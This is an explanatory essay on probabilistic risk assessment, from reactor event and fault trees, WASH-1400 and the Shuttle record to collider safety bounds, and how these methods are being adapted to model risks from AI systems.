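The analyst first draws an event tree, which starts from something going wrong and works forward in time, splitting wherever a safeguard can work or fail. The plant loses outside power once every ten years on average. Backup power then either comes on or doesn't. If it doesn't, the staff try to restore power before the fuel overheats, and they fail one time in ten.

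The chance that backup power fails is harder to estimate, because no plant has had enough of these failures to calculate a rate. The analyst therefore draws a fault tree, which starts from the failure and works backward to its causes. This plant has two generators. Either one could power the pumps alone, but both feed them through the same switch. Backup power fails if both generators fail or if the switch fails.

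Each generator fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies the two probabilities to get a one-in-a-million chance that both fail. The switch fails once in 100,000 demands, or ten times in a million. Backup power fails if both generators fail or the switch fails. Because these events are rare, the analyst can add their probabilities to get about 11 failures in a million demands, the figure used in the event tree.

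| Path after outside power fails | Calculation | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power works | 0.1 × 0.999989 | about 1 in 10 |
| Backup fails, staff restore power in time | 0.1 × 0.000011 × 0.9 | about 1 in 1 million |
| Backup fails, staff do not restore power in time | 0.1 × 0.000011 × 0.1 | about 1 in 9 million |

The core melts only on the last path. A full assessment repeats this analysis for every other way an accident could start and adds up the results.

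The tree is useful even if the numbers are rough. It shows that the switch causes ten times as many backup failures as the pair of generators, so the owner should buy a second switch before a third generator.

### Safeguards that fail together

The one-in-a-million figure depends on the generators failing independently, but real generators often share a fuel supply, a maintenance crew and a location. Suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both. These shared causes disable both generators 0.05 × 1/1,000 of the time, or 50 times in a million. The other 95% of failures are independent and coincide 0.00095² of the time, or about 0.9 times in a million. Both generators therefore fail together about 51 times in a million, rather than once.

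With this correction, the chance of a melt in the example rises from one in 9 million per year to about one in 1.6 million. A third generator of the same kind would barely help, because a flood that disables two generators in a basement will disable the third as well. The chance of losing every generator would stay at about 50 in a million, whereas it would fall to one in a billion if all failures were independent. A different make of generator on higher ground would help more.

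Almost all of the answer now comes from the 5% figure, which has the least data behind it because operators record many single failures but few simultaneous ones. An engineer who knows the plant can identify what the generators share, but estimating how often it will fail usually takes judgment.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory described a hypothetical reactor accident that could kill 3,400 people. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the US Atomic Energy Commission took the accident's probability from a poll of experts, who put it at around one in a million per reactor per year. The Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

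Fifteen years later the Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk instead. His team of about 60 people took three years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as regulator, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its document number, WASH-1400.

The team used event trees to lay out thousands of accident paths. For each safety system on those paths, it built fault trees from data on component failures and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. Adding up the probabilities of the paths that ended in a melted core gave about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the 100 reactors the team expected to be running by about 1980, that meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The team put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities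 at a factor of five in either direction, so the range for a core melt would be one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 per reactor per year.

They then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data to estimate deaths. Most meltdowns would kill nobody outright. In the executive summary, they put the chance that any of the 100 plants would kill 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so in an American city. They conceded that no one could prove they had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the overall risk much.

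Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included earlier critics, earlier defenders and people new to the argument. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) defended the method, arguing that fault trees and event trees are only applied logic and that the NRC should use them more. The study had already proved useful by identifying a check valve problem that contributed more than anything else to the chance of a core melt in one of the two main reactor types. By 1978 the affected plants had dealt with it.

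The reviewers had much less confidence in the numbers. They couldn't tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. They were certain that the uncertainty range around it was too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. The study overstated the risk in some ways, because its analysts had often picked cautious values, as regulators do, and had not allowed for staff improvising, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. It understated the risk in other ways, especially through its weak treatment of failures with a common cause. The data were often sparse, and some of the statistical methods were wrong.

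Real failures also don't always fit a tree. A valve can be open, shut or leaking, and a fire can range from trivial to ruinous. The group did not believe the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

Rasmussen's team used engineers' opinions where it had no data. Lewis and colleagues accepted this in principle and compared it to betting on horses, where the final odds closely match the results over the long run. The comparison is generous, because racegoers learn the result within minutes, while an engineer who estimates how often a large pipe will burst may never see one burst.

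The group wrote that no fault tree can include everything, and that analysts can only try to show, with reasonable assurance, that what they left out is small. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit that experience had already set.

Much of the damage to the study's reputation came from its summary. The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), describes the team as presenting its low probabilities with "an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and agreed that the study had not had adequate peer review.

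### What happened to the reactors

Two months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the NRC was not giving them enough attention. The trees had been a good guide to the sources of danger, even if the overall risk estimates were open to doubt.

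The industry considered the totals acceptable. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute argued that WASH-1400 had understated the risk by a factor of less than four at worst, and had more probably overstated it. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, compared the study with the operating record of American, foreign and naval reactors and concluded that the study's core-melt figure could not be an underestimate.

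About 100 American reactors have now run for over forty years, giving more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core melt. At the study's central estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number over that period is about 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18%. Exactly one melt would be about twice as likely if the true rate were five times higher, at the top of the study's range. The American record is therefore slight evidence for a higher rate, but it is compatible with both.

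WASH-1400's central estimate fits the worldwide record less well. Reactors of the general type that the study covered have run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implies fewer than one core melt. There have been four, one at Three Mile Island and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. That is about one in 4,000 reactor-years, at the edge of the range that Lewis and colleagues called too narrow. WASH-1400 assessed only American plants, but the Fukushima reactors were similar to one of the two plants that Rasmussen's team had used as models.

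The strength of the evidence against the study's estimate of one in 20,000 depends on whether one counts melted cores or accidents. The three Fukushima cores melted because one tsunami disabled all but one of the site's emergency diesel generators. If the estimate were right, four independent melts would have less than a 1% chance of happening, so they would be strong evidence against it. Two accidents, one of which destroyed three reactors, are much weaker evidence, since the chance of two or more is about 17%. The study's central figure may have been a tolerable estimate of how often such accidents start. But multiplying it by the number of reactors treats their risks as independent, which leaves out the possibility that one event melts several cores, as happened at Fukushima.

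### People do not notice missing branches

Lewis and colleagues wanted assurance that the omitted branches were small. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people can give that assurance. They showed subjects a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. The subjects estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, and assigned about 8 to "all other problems".

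Other subjects saw the same tree without three of the named branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so these subjects should have given that branch as much as subjects with the full tree had given it and the three missing branches combined.

| Branches left out | What "all other problems" should have been | What subjects gave |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 47% | 14% |
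| Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61% | 23% |

The subjects reassigned most of the probability of the omitted branches to the branches they were shown. Drivers know that batteries go flat, but people shown a diagram that left out the battery mostly failed to consider it. Experienced garage mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

The experiment also showed that people judged a cause more probable when the diagram split it into two branches. The person who draws the tree therefore influences the estimates before anyone gives a number, and may not know it. Cars are an easy case, since a mechanic has seen most of the ways a car can fail to start. A reactor engineer has less experience to draw on when asked whether a tree is complete, and the subjects' mistake suggests that being unable to think of a missing branch is poor evidence that the tree is complete.

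Judgment researchers can help specialists here without knowing any engineering. They can ask for a list of causes before showing anyone the diagram, or show different versions of it to different people and see how much the estimates differ.

### The Space Shuttle

An organisation's official risk estimate sometimes leaves out what its own staff know. After the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that people at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at between one in 100 and one in 100,000 per flight. The higher estimates came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that if the chance were one in 100,000, NASA could launch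 a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman compared this with an outside view, the failure record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches, or about one in 25. Feynman accepted that mature rockets did better, failing perhaps once in 50 launches, and that great care might get the rate below one in 100. He thought one in 1,000 probably could not be achieved.

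NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two Shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, a rate of about one in 68 missions. If the engineers' estimate of one in 100 was correct, the probability of losing at least two was about 39%. If the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 was correct, it was about one in a million. The observed rate was close to the engineers' estimate and more than a thousand times the managers' estimate.

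The managers had warnings from earlier flights, when hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. In one case the gas had eroded a ring a third of the way through, and because the ring had held, NASA officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design called for no erosion, so any erosion meant that the designers had not understood something. Before *Columbia*, pieces of insulating foam had struck Shuttles on earlier flights without destroying them. In both cases people were reassured because a surprise had done no harm, but the surprise was a sign of a failure they had not modelled.

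The engineers were closer to the hardware than the managers, but they also had less reason to want a small number. We can't separate these two explanations using the record, so it doesn't justify always believing the engineers.

### Adapting the method to AI

An analyst can assess an electricity grid by drawing its generators, lines and transformers and combining their known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues, of the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, explain why this method doesn't carry over to modern AI. A neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates, and its developers train it rather than designing its behaviour step by step. It may also satisfy its objective in ways nobody foresaw. The researchers compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

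Their framework keeps the idea of tracing paths to harm and changes most of the rest. Assessors start from a taxonomy with four headings:

- capabilities, or what the system can do
- domain knowledge, such as what it knows about viruses or software flaws
- affordances, the tools, access and surroundings that let it act
- impact domains, the people, institutions or parts of nature that it could harm.

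Assessors take each item, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from both the system's strengths and its weaknesses. An AI system might be excellent at planning, for example, but poor at noticing side effects. They then trace how the harm would unfold and spread through society, working forward from the system and backward from the damage, much as event trees and fault trees do.

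Assessors choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, for instance to the nearest factor of ten, instead of exact probabilities. They also write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that covering many risks means studying each less closely. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

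The taxonomy is a sensible response to the car experiment because it prompts people to consider branches they might otherwise leave out. But its most detailed level contains only examples, so assessors have to add the hazards specific to their system. The bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 0.037%, but assessors still have to choose between one in 100 and one in 1,000 without failure data. Anchoring and availability affect that choice as much as any other.

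### The 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes the classical method as a poor fit for AI unless analysts adapt it heavily. The method requires analysts to know in advance, at least broadly, how a system can fail. That is hard with large language models, which work in open-ended settings, can fail in ways that hide the error, and reach their outputs by a process that people can't readily inspect. This view comes from earlier work by the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, and the paper presents it as a starting point rather than as a finding of the workshop.

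Koessler and Schuett (2023) had similarly argued in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that fault and event trees alone may be too simple, because an AI catastrophe would involve economic, political and social events as well as broken components. Jackson and colleagues consider the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues a robust way to adapt the method, but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so this is not an independent endorsement.

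Several of the reactor study's problems came up again in the workshop's discussion of how to build the models. The worst is dependence between uncertain quantities. A model with five such quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has 45. Most current models assume no correlations, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

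Suppose an attack needs five steps, and an AI system has a 20% chance of being good enough to complete each one. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.2⁵ of the time, or about once in 3,000 attempts. If all five depend on the same underlying ability, a system that can do one can do them all, and the chance is 20%. The assumption about correlation changes the answer by a factor of 625, far more than better estimates for the separate steps are likely to change it. People tend to overestimate the probability of a long chain of events when they judge it by intuition. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects this error, but the result can be far too low if the steps are correlated.

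Incomplete coverage is another old problem. A team can model only some of the ways in which AI could cause a disaster, so many current methods in effect give a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can still show which safeguard removes the most risk from the modelled scenarios, but showing that a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound.

More detail would not necessarily improve a model. Participants doubted that the available data justify very complex models, which can look precise while depending on guesses. A model also goes out of date quickly because attackers and defenders respond to each other, unlike mechanical parts such as pumps and valves. Jackson and colleagues suggest tracking every assumption and revising the model when one fails, for instance after the release of a much more capable AI system.

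Participants broadly agreed that the field should build several models and compare them. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, the paper argues, confidence should rise, and if they disagree, the disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Two models might also differ widely on the expected damage yet rank the same safeguards first, which may be all a decision requires. This is good advice as long as the models really differ. If three teams have read the same papers and left out the same branch, their models will agree and share the same error.

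Analysts can't check such a model against past AI catastrophes, but they can check some of its parts, for example with trials that measure how much AI helps novices. Active Site's trial of mid-2025 systems would have contradicted a model of biological risk that assumed a large benefit for novices. That would have been worth knowing even though the trial did not test the other steps to a pandemic.

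### Signs that a model is incomplete

A reader who can't check the engineering can still look for risks that a study counts as zero. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that has long criticised the nuclear industry, complains that plant risk studies assume that ageing does no damage, that reactor pressure vessels cannot fail and that workers make far fewer mistakes than they do. The Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had to close because its vessel had become brittle. Rasmussen's team had at least considered vessel failure before setting it aside as too unlikely to matter. A study that leaves out a risk should explain why, so that readers can judge the reasons.

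After each incident, analysts should look for its path in the tree. If the path is there, they can adjust its probability. If they repeatedly have to add new branches, the tree is probably missing others. They should also check incidents that did no harm, such as the O-ring erosion on shuttle flights before the *Challenger* accident.

Very small probability estimates also deserve suspicion. An estimate of one in a billion usually comes from multiplying several modest probabilities, and it holds only if no single cause, such as a flood, a saboteur or a shared software error, can defeat all the safeguards at once. It may also be smaller than the chance that the argument contains a mistake. Giving a range does not help if the range reflects only uncertainty about the numbers in the tree, because a missing branch can put the true probability outside that range.

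The most direct way to check the model for gaps is to have two teams build it separately. Suppose each lists 20 ways for the accident to happen, and ten appear on both lists. Each team has found half of what the other found, which suggests that each finds about half of what exists. That would mean about 40 ways in all. The teams have listed 30 between them, so about ten are still missing. Teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which makes this estimate too low. At least one team should therefore include people from outside the industry.

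## Bounding the chance of something that has never happened

An accident model requires failure rates for the system's parts. When nobody knows those rates, an assessor can still count the years in which the event could have happened but didn't. For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. About 80 years without use does not mean that the chance of use next year is zero, and two simple rules turn such a record into a number.

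### Two rules for an empty record

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that amounts to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. After 80 years without the event, the rule gives an annual probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (80 + 2), or about 1.2%. It assumes that, before considering the record, every annual probability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the annual probability is p, the chance of 80 years in a row without the event is (1 − p)⁸⁰. Averaging all possible values of p, weighted by that chance as Bayes' rule requires, gives 1/82.

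The rule of three gives an upper bound on p, the annual chance of the event. To find the value of p at which 80 years without the event would have had only a 5% chance, the assessor solves (1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05. The answer is about 3.7%, and dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same figure. A higher p would make the record surprising, while every lower value, including zero, fits it well enough. People sometimes quote such a bound as an estimate, which overstates what the record shows.

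Both rules assume that the chance is the same every year and the years are independent. Laplace's rule also depends on a starting assumption that is strange for disasters, because it implies a 50% chance of the event in the first year. A common alternative adds half a year with the event and half a year without it, instead of a whole year of each, and gives 0.6%. More years without the event would not show which rule is better, because Laplace's estimate would stay about twice the other.

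Laplace's rule is also easy to misuse over long periods. Compounding 1.2% a year over the next 80 years gives a 63% chance of at least one event. The rule actually implies 50%, because the annual estimate should fall after each further quiet year.

### Which years to count

Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, which by Laplace's rule suggests an annual chance of extinction of about one in 300,000. Starting the count in 1945, when nuclear weapons arrived, gives one in 82, more than 3,600 times as high. The longer record mostly reflects the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and natural diseases, because nuclear weapons existed for so little of it. Counting from 1945 covers the right period, but the result mainly reflects how short that period is. The same rule would give any technology a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster next year after a single year without one.

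Past frequencies are most misleading when the technology is changing. Suppose the annual risk doubles every ten years. Most of the risk over the past 80 years then fell in the last two decades, and 80 years without a catastrophe provide only as much evidence about today's risk as about 15 years at today's level would. The rule-of-three upper bound on today's annual risk rises from 3.7% to nearly 20%. A statistician can do this calculation but needs a specialist to say whether the risk has been doubling, falling or staying the same.

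Specialists do not always agree on whether the historical record overstates or understates current risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, give two examples from biology. The virologist Ron Fouchier argues that anyone using old laboratory records must allow for improving safety standards. David Manheim argues that global travel, crowded cities and factory farming may have made a biological catastrophe more likely than the historical record implies. Both could be right, since laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks are different hazards.

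When a record contains few or no catastrophes, an assessor can learn more from it by counting near misses. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no impact. The same century may contain many asteroids that passed close by, and counting those gives a better estimate. Another method is to fit a curve to smaller events, such as minor epidemics or terrorist attacks, and extend it to sizes nobody has seen. The estimate then depends on the shape of the curve where there are no data.

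A third method is to break the event into steps that have each happened separately and multiply their probabilities. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby did this to estimate the risk that research on modified influenza viruses would start a pandemic, and so did Fouchier. According to Beard and colleagues, the two estimates used the same simple model but differed by a factor of more than ten million. The disagreement came from different readings of the same history, not from the arithmetic.

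### Colliders and cosmic rays

A new particle collider has no track record, but physicists found a substitute for one in nature. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. The physicist Frank Wilczek discussed a hypothetical danger in *Scientific American*. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that he called a disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the story, and the laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the risks.

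The strangelet, a lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei, got the most attention. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract and absorb nearby nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole Earth into strange matter. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, thought this extremely unlikely on theoretical grounds. The disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last, those lumps to have a negative charge, and the collider to be able to make them.

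They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no atmosphere to block them and plenty of iron in its surface, so these impacts are in effect natural collider experiments. They estimated that about 10²⁸ suitable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred there. A strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and would usually break up before it stopped, so they assumed that only one in a million survived. That leaves the equivalent of 10²² tests, all of them harmless. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, and dividing that by 10²² gives a bound of two in 100 billion.

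The bound depends on which cosmic-ray collisions with the Moon count as comparable to RHIC's. RHIC was to collide gold nuclei, which are far rarer than iron nuclei in cosmic rays, at higher energies than most of the lunar collisions reached.

| Lunar collisions counted | Number in the Moon's lifetime | Bound on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, including lower energies | 10²⁸ | 2 in 100 billion |
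| Gold and similar nuclei on iron, including lower energies | 10²³ | 2 in a million |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 2 × 10²² | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold and similar nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energies | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none |

The reference-class problem arises here too, because the more closely the natural collisions resemble RHIC's, the fewer there are and the weaker the bound. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory suggests that lower energies are better for making strangelets and that iron is nearly as good as gold. Those are reasonable grounds, but they make the bound depend on the theory it was meant to check.

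Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, took the worst case more seriously. A collider fires two beams at each other, so the debris can be almost at rest, whereas debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon keeps moving. If strangelets formed only in the slow debris, none would survive on the Moon, and the Moon's continued existence would not show that colliders are safe. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide nearly head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and destroy the stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the risk from RHIC could be at most about two in a billion per year.

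Jaffe and colleagues found a gap in this argument too. A strangelet that lasted a millionth of a second could stop inside the collider's shielding and start to grow, but one made in space would decay long before a star formed. They thought this scenario contrived but conceded that observation alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit, and said their confidence came from the physics.

### Kent's objections

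Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, accepted that the true risk might well be zero, but in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) he objected to the conclusions the physicists had drawn from their bounds. Dar and colleagues had written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound was two in a billion per year, which over 500 million years allows for one expected catastrophe, and so for a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven review had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent's criticism and refined the bound to one in 100,000. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation based on the revised version.

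In a 2015 note, Kent explained that the physicists had derived the lunar bounds by setting the risk at the level where one dangerous strangelet would be expected over the Moon's lifetime. At that level, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size. By the rule of three, ruling out a risk with 95% confidence takes three expected events, so each bound would be three times as high. This correction is small compared with the differences between the rows of the table.

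Kent's main objection concerned what counts as an acceptable risk. Multiplying a bound by the world's population, then about six billion, gives the largest number of expected deaths that the bound allows. That number is 120 for Dar and colleagues' bound over ten years and 60,000 for the weakest of the revised Brookhaven bounds. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the risk with British rules on nuclear waste, which did not allow a chance above one in a million per year of killing a handful of people. Applying the same standard to everyone alive gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ per year, some two million times stricter than Dar and colleagues' bound. Counting future generations would make the limit stricter still.

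Alvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the population. His objection is fair if someone treats the product as a forecast, because a bound of 120 expected deaths is compatible with no risk at all. But Kent was asking whether the bound alone was reassuring enough, and multiplying is the correct way to answer that. The better defence of RHIC was that theory implied a true risk far below the bound, though this defence depends on how far the theory should be trusted.

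Kent also considered the argument that a small chance of a very valuable discovery might offset a small risk. Some people involved in the decision favoured an "asteroid test", which accepts a man-made risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die of natural causes. Knowledge of particle physics does not settle these disagreements about values. Kent wanted society to agree on a limit for such risks before the next experiment, with input from experts who had no stake in the experiment.

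### Nobody records an extinction

An extinction would leave nobody to record it, which complicates any argument from survival. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) imagine a universe in which something sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years. Anyone alive to study the question would live in a region that had been lucky, so the Earth's long history does not by itself show that such disasters are rare.

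Catastrophes that some people could survive produce a weaker version of the same effect. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model in which a catastrophe has probability P and humans have a chance Q of surviving it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that people alive afterward find the event in their past is PQ ÷ (PQ + 1 − P). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that is about 9%, so the record makes the event look much less likely than it was. The effect is much smaller for the 80 years without nuclear attacks, because most nuclear attacks would leave plenty of witnesses.

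Tegmark and Bostrom first get around the problem by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. If any planet from Mercury to Neptune had turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter, we could still detect its gravity, so we know that none has. This evidence does not help if a planet's destruction would also have released particles that destroyed the Earth. The survival of distant planets and very old stars makes that possibility less worrying.

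This check does not work for vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough event might tip it into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, so nobody could see it coming or observe the other places it had destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. The chance that a region of space lasts for a time t falls as e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time between disasters. If τ were one billion years, a region would be e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to survive until four billion years before the Earth formed as to survive until the Earth formed. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early. Comparing the Earth's date with estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that τ is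 more than about a billion years.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the method fails for most disasters. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not exist yet. If the danger begins only when the planet forms, planets that formed early and late have the same chance of lasting long enough to produce observers, so we cannot infer the danger from the Earth's formation date. Vacuum decay is different because it would destroy a region of space whether or not it contained a planet. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the formation date only for vacuum decay and thank Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes in the first version.

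To get a figure for colliders, Tegmark and Bostrom assumed that nature triggers such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, which gives a chance of at most one in a trillion per year. Kent pointed out that the factor is only ten on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven review. The method works only for disasters that could also happen naturally, so Tegmark and Bostrom say that it does not apply to nuclear war or engineered microbes.

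### The Large Hadron Collider

Physicists used the cosmic-ray argument again in 2008, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). At the request of CERN's management, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) updated a 2003 safety report in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. Four of the five authors worked in CERN's own theory division. The group calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision had struck the Earth, the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and that the Sun had undergone the equivalent of about a billion.

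This time the main worry was microscopic black holes, and the difference between slow and fast debris mattered again. The safety case, which relies on detailed work by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, has three layers:

- A microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once by a process called Hawking radiation. Physicists widely accept this process, though nobody has observed it directly.
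- If black holes did not evaporate, most would carry an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and Sun in their billions, with no visible harm.
- If they were both stable and neutral, fast ones could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them. Black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, and astronomers can see old ones.

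This is a better design than a single long argument because each layer covers the case where the previous one fails. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger" but gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano, one of the colleagues, cited odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The chance that a figure that small is wrong is far greater than the figure itself.

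### Adding the chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report that gives odds of one in a billion has calculated P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The argument may also be unsound, and the full probability has to cover both cases:

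P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the risk is one in 10,000. The first term is still about one in a billion. The second is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. The total is about one in ten million, roughly 100 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Recalculating the first term more precisely would make no difference. If the report had estimated a risk of 10%, the same correction would be too small to notice.

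An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet, which was a failure of theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software gave results in imperial units and another treated them as metric, which was a failure of calculation.

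The best example of a failed model is Castle Bravo, an American test of a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the general physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that supplied much of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The designers were leading specialists in an exact science and knew that a mistake could be deadly, so Castle Bravo is good evidence that the chance of a flaw is not tiny even under such conditions. But it doesn't show how likely a flaw is to hide a catastrophe, since the bomb was only about two to four times as powerful as predicted.

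Ord and colleagues used retractions of published papers to get a rough error rate. One statistical study estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. Some retractions are for fraud, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Collider safety arguments can also be long. The one by Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, and if each has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is far larger than the bound it produced.

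Arguments for collider safety have also failed. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the observer-selection problem in its safety case. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* notes that Wilczek's theoretical argument that no accelerator of the time could make black holes rested on assumptions that string theory later undermined. Neither discovery showed that a collider was dangerous, but both weakened arguments that leading physicists had thought sound.

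### Are the added terms guesses?

One objection is that the correction replaces a careful calculation with two guesses. The second guess, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, greatly affects the result. If that chance is one in 1,000, the total risk in the example is about one in a million. If it is one in a million, the total is only about two in a billion, and the correction hardly matters. Ord and colleagues agree that this chance is the hardest part to estimate.

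Leaving out the term still amounts to guessing that the argument cannot be wrong, or that nothing could happen if it were. Assessors can take an outside view of the chance of a flaw by checking how often comparable arguments turned out to be mistaken. Estimating the other quantity, the risk someone would assign without the argument, takes knowledge of the hazard. If a proof that a collider is safe turns out to be flawed, for example, a physicist may still have other reasons to think the collider is not dangerous.

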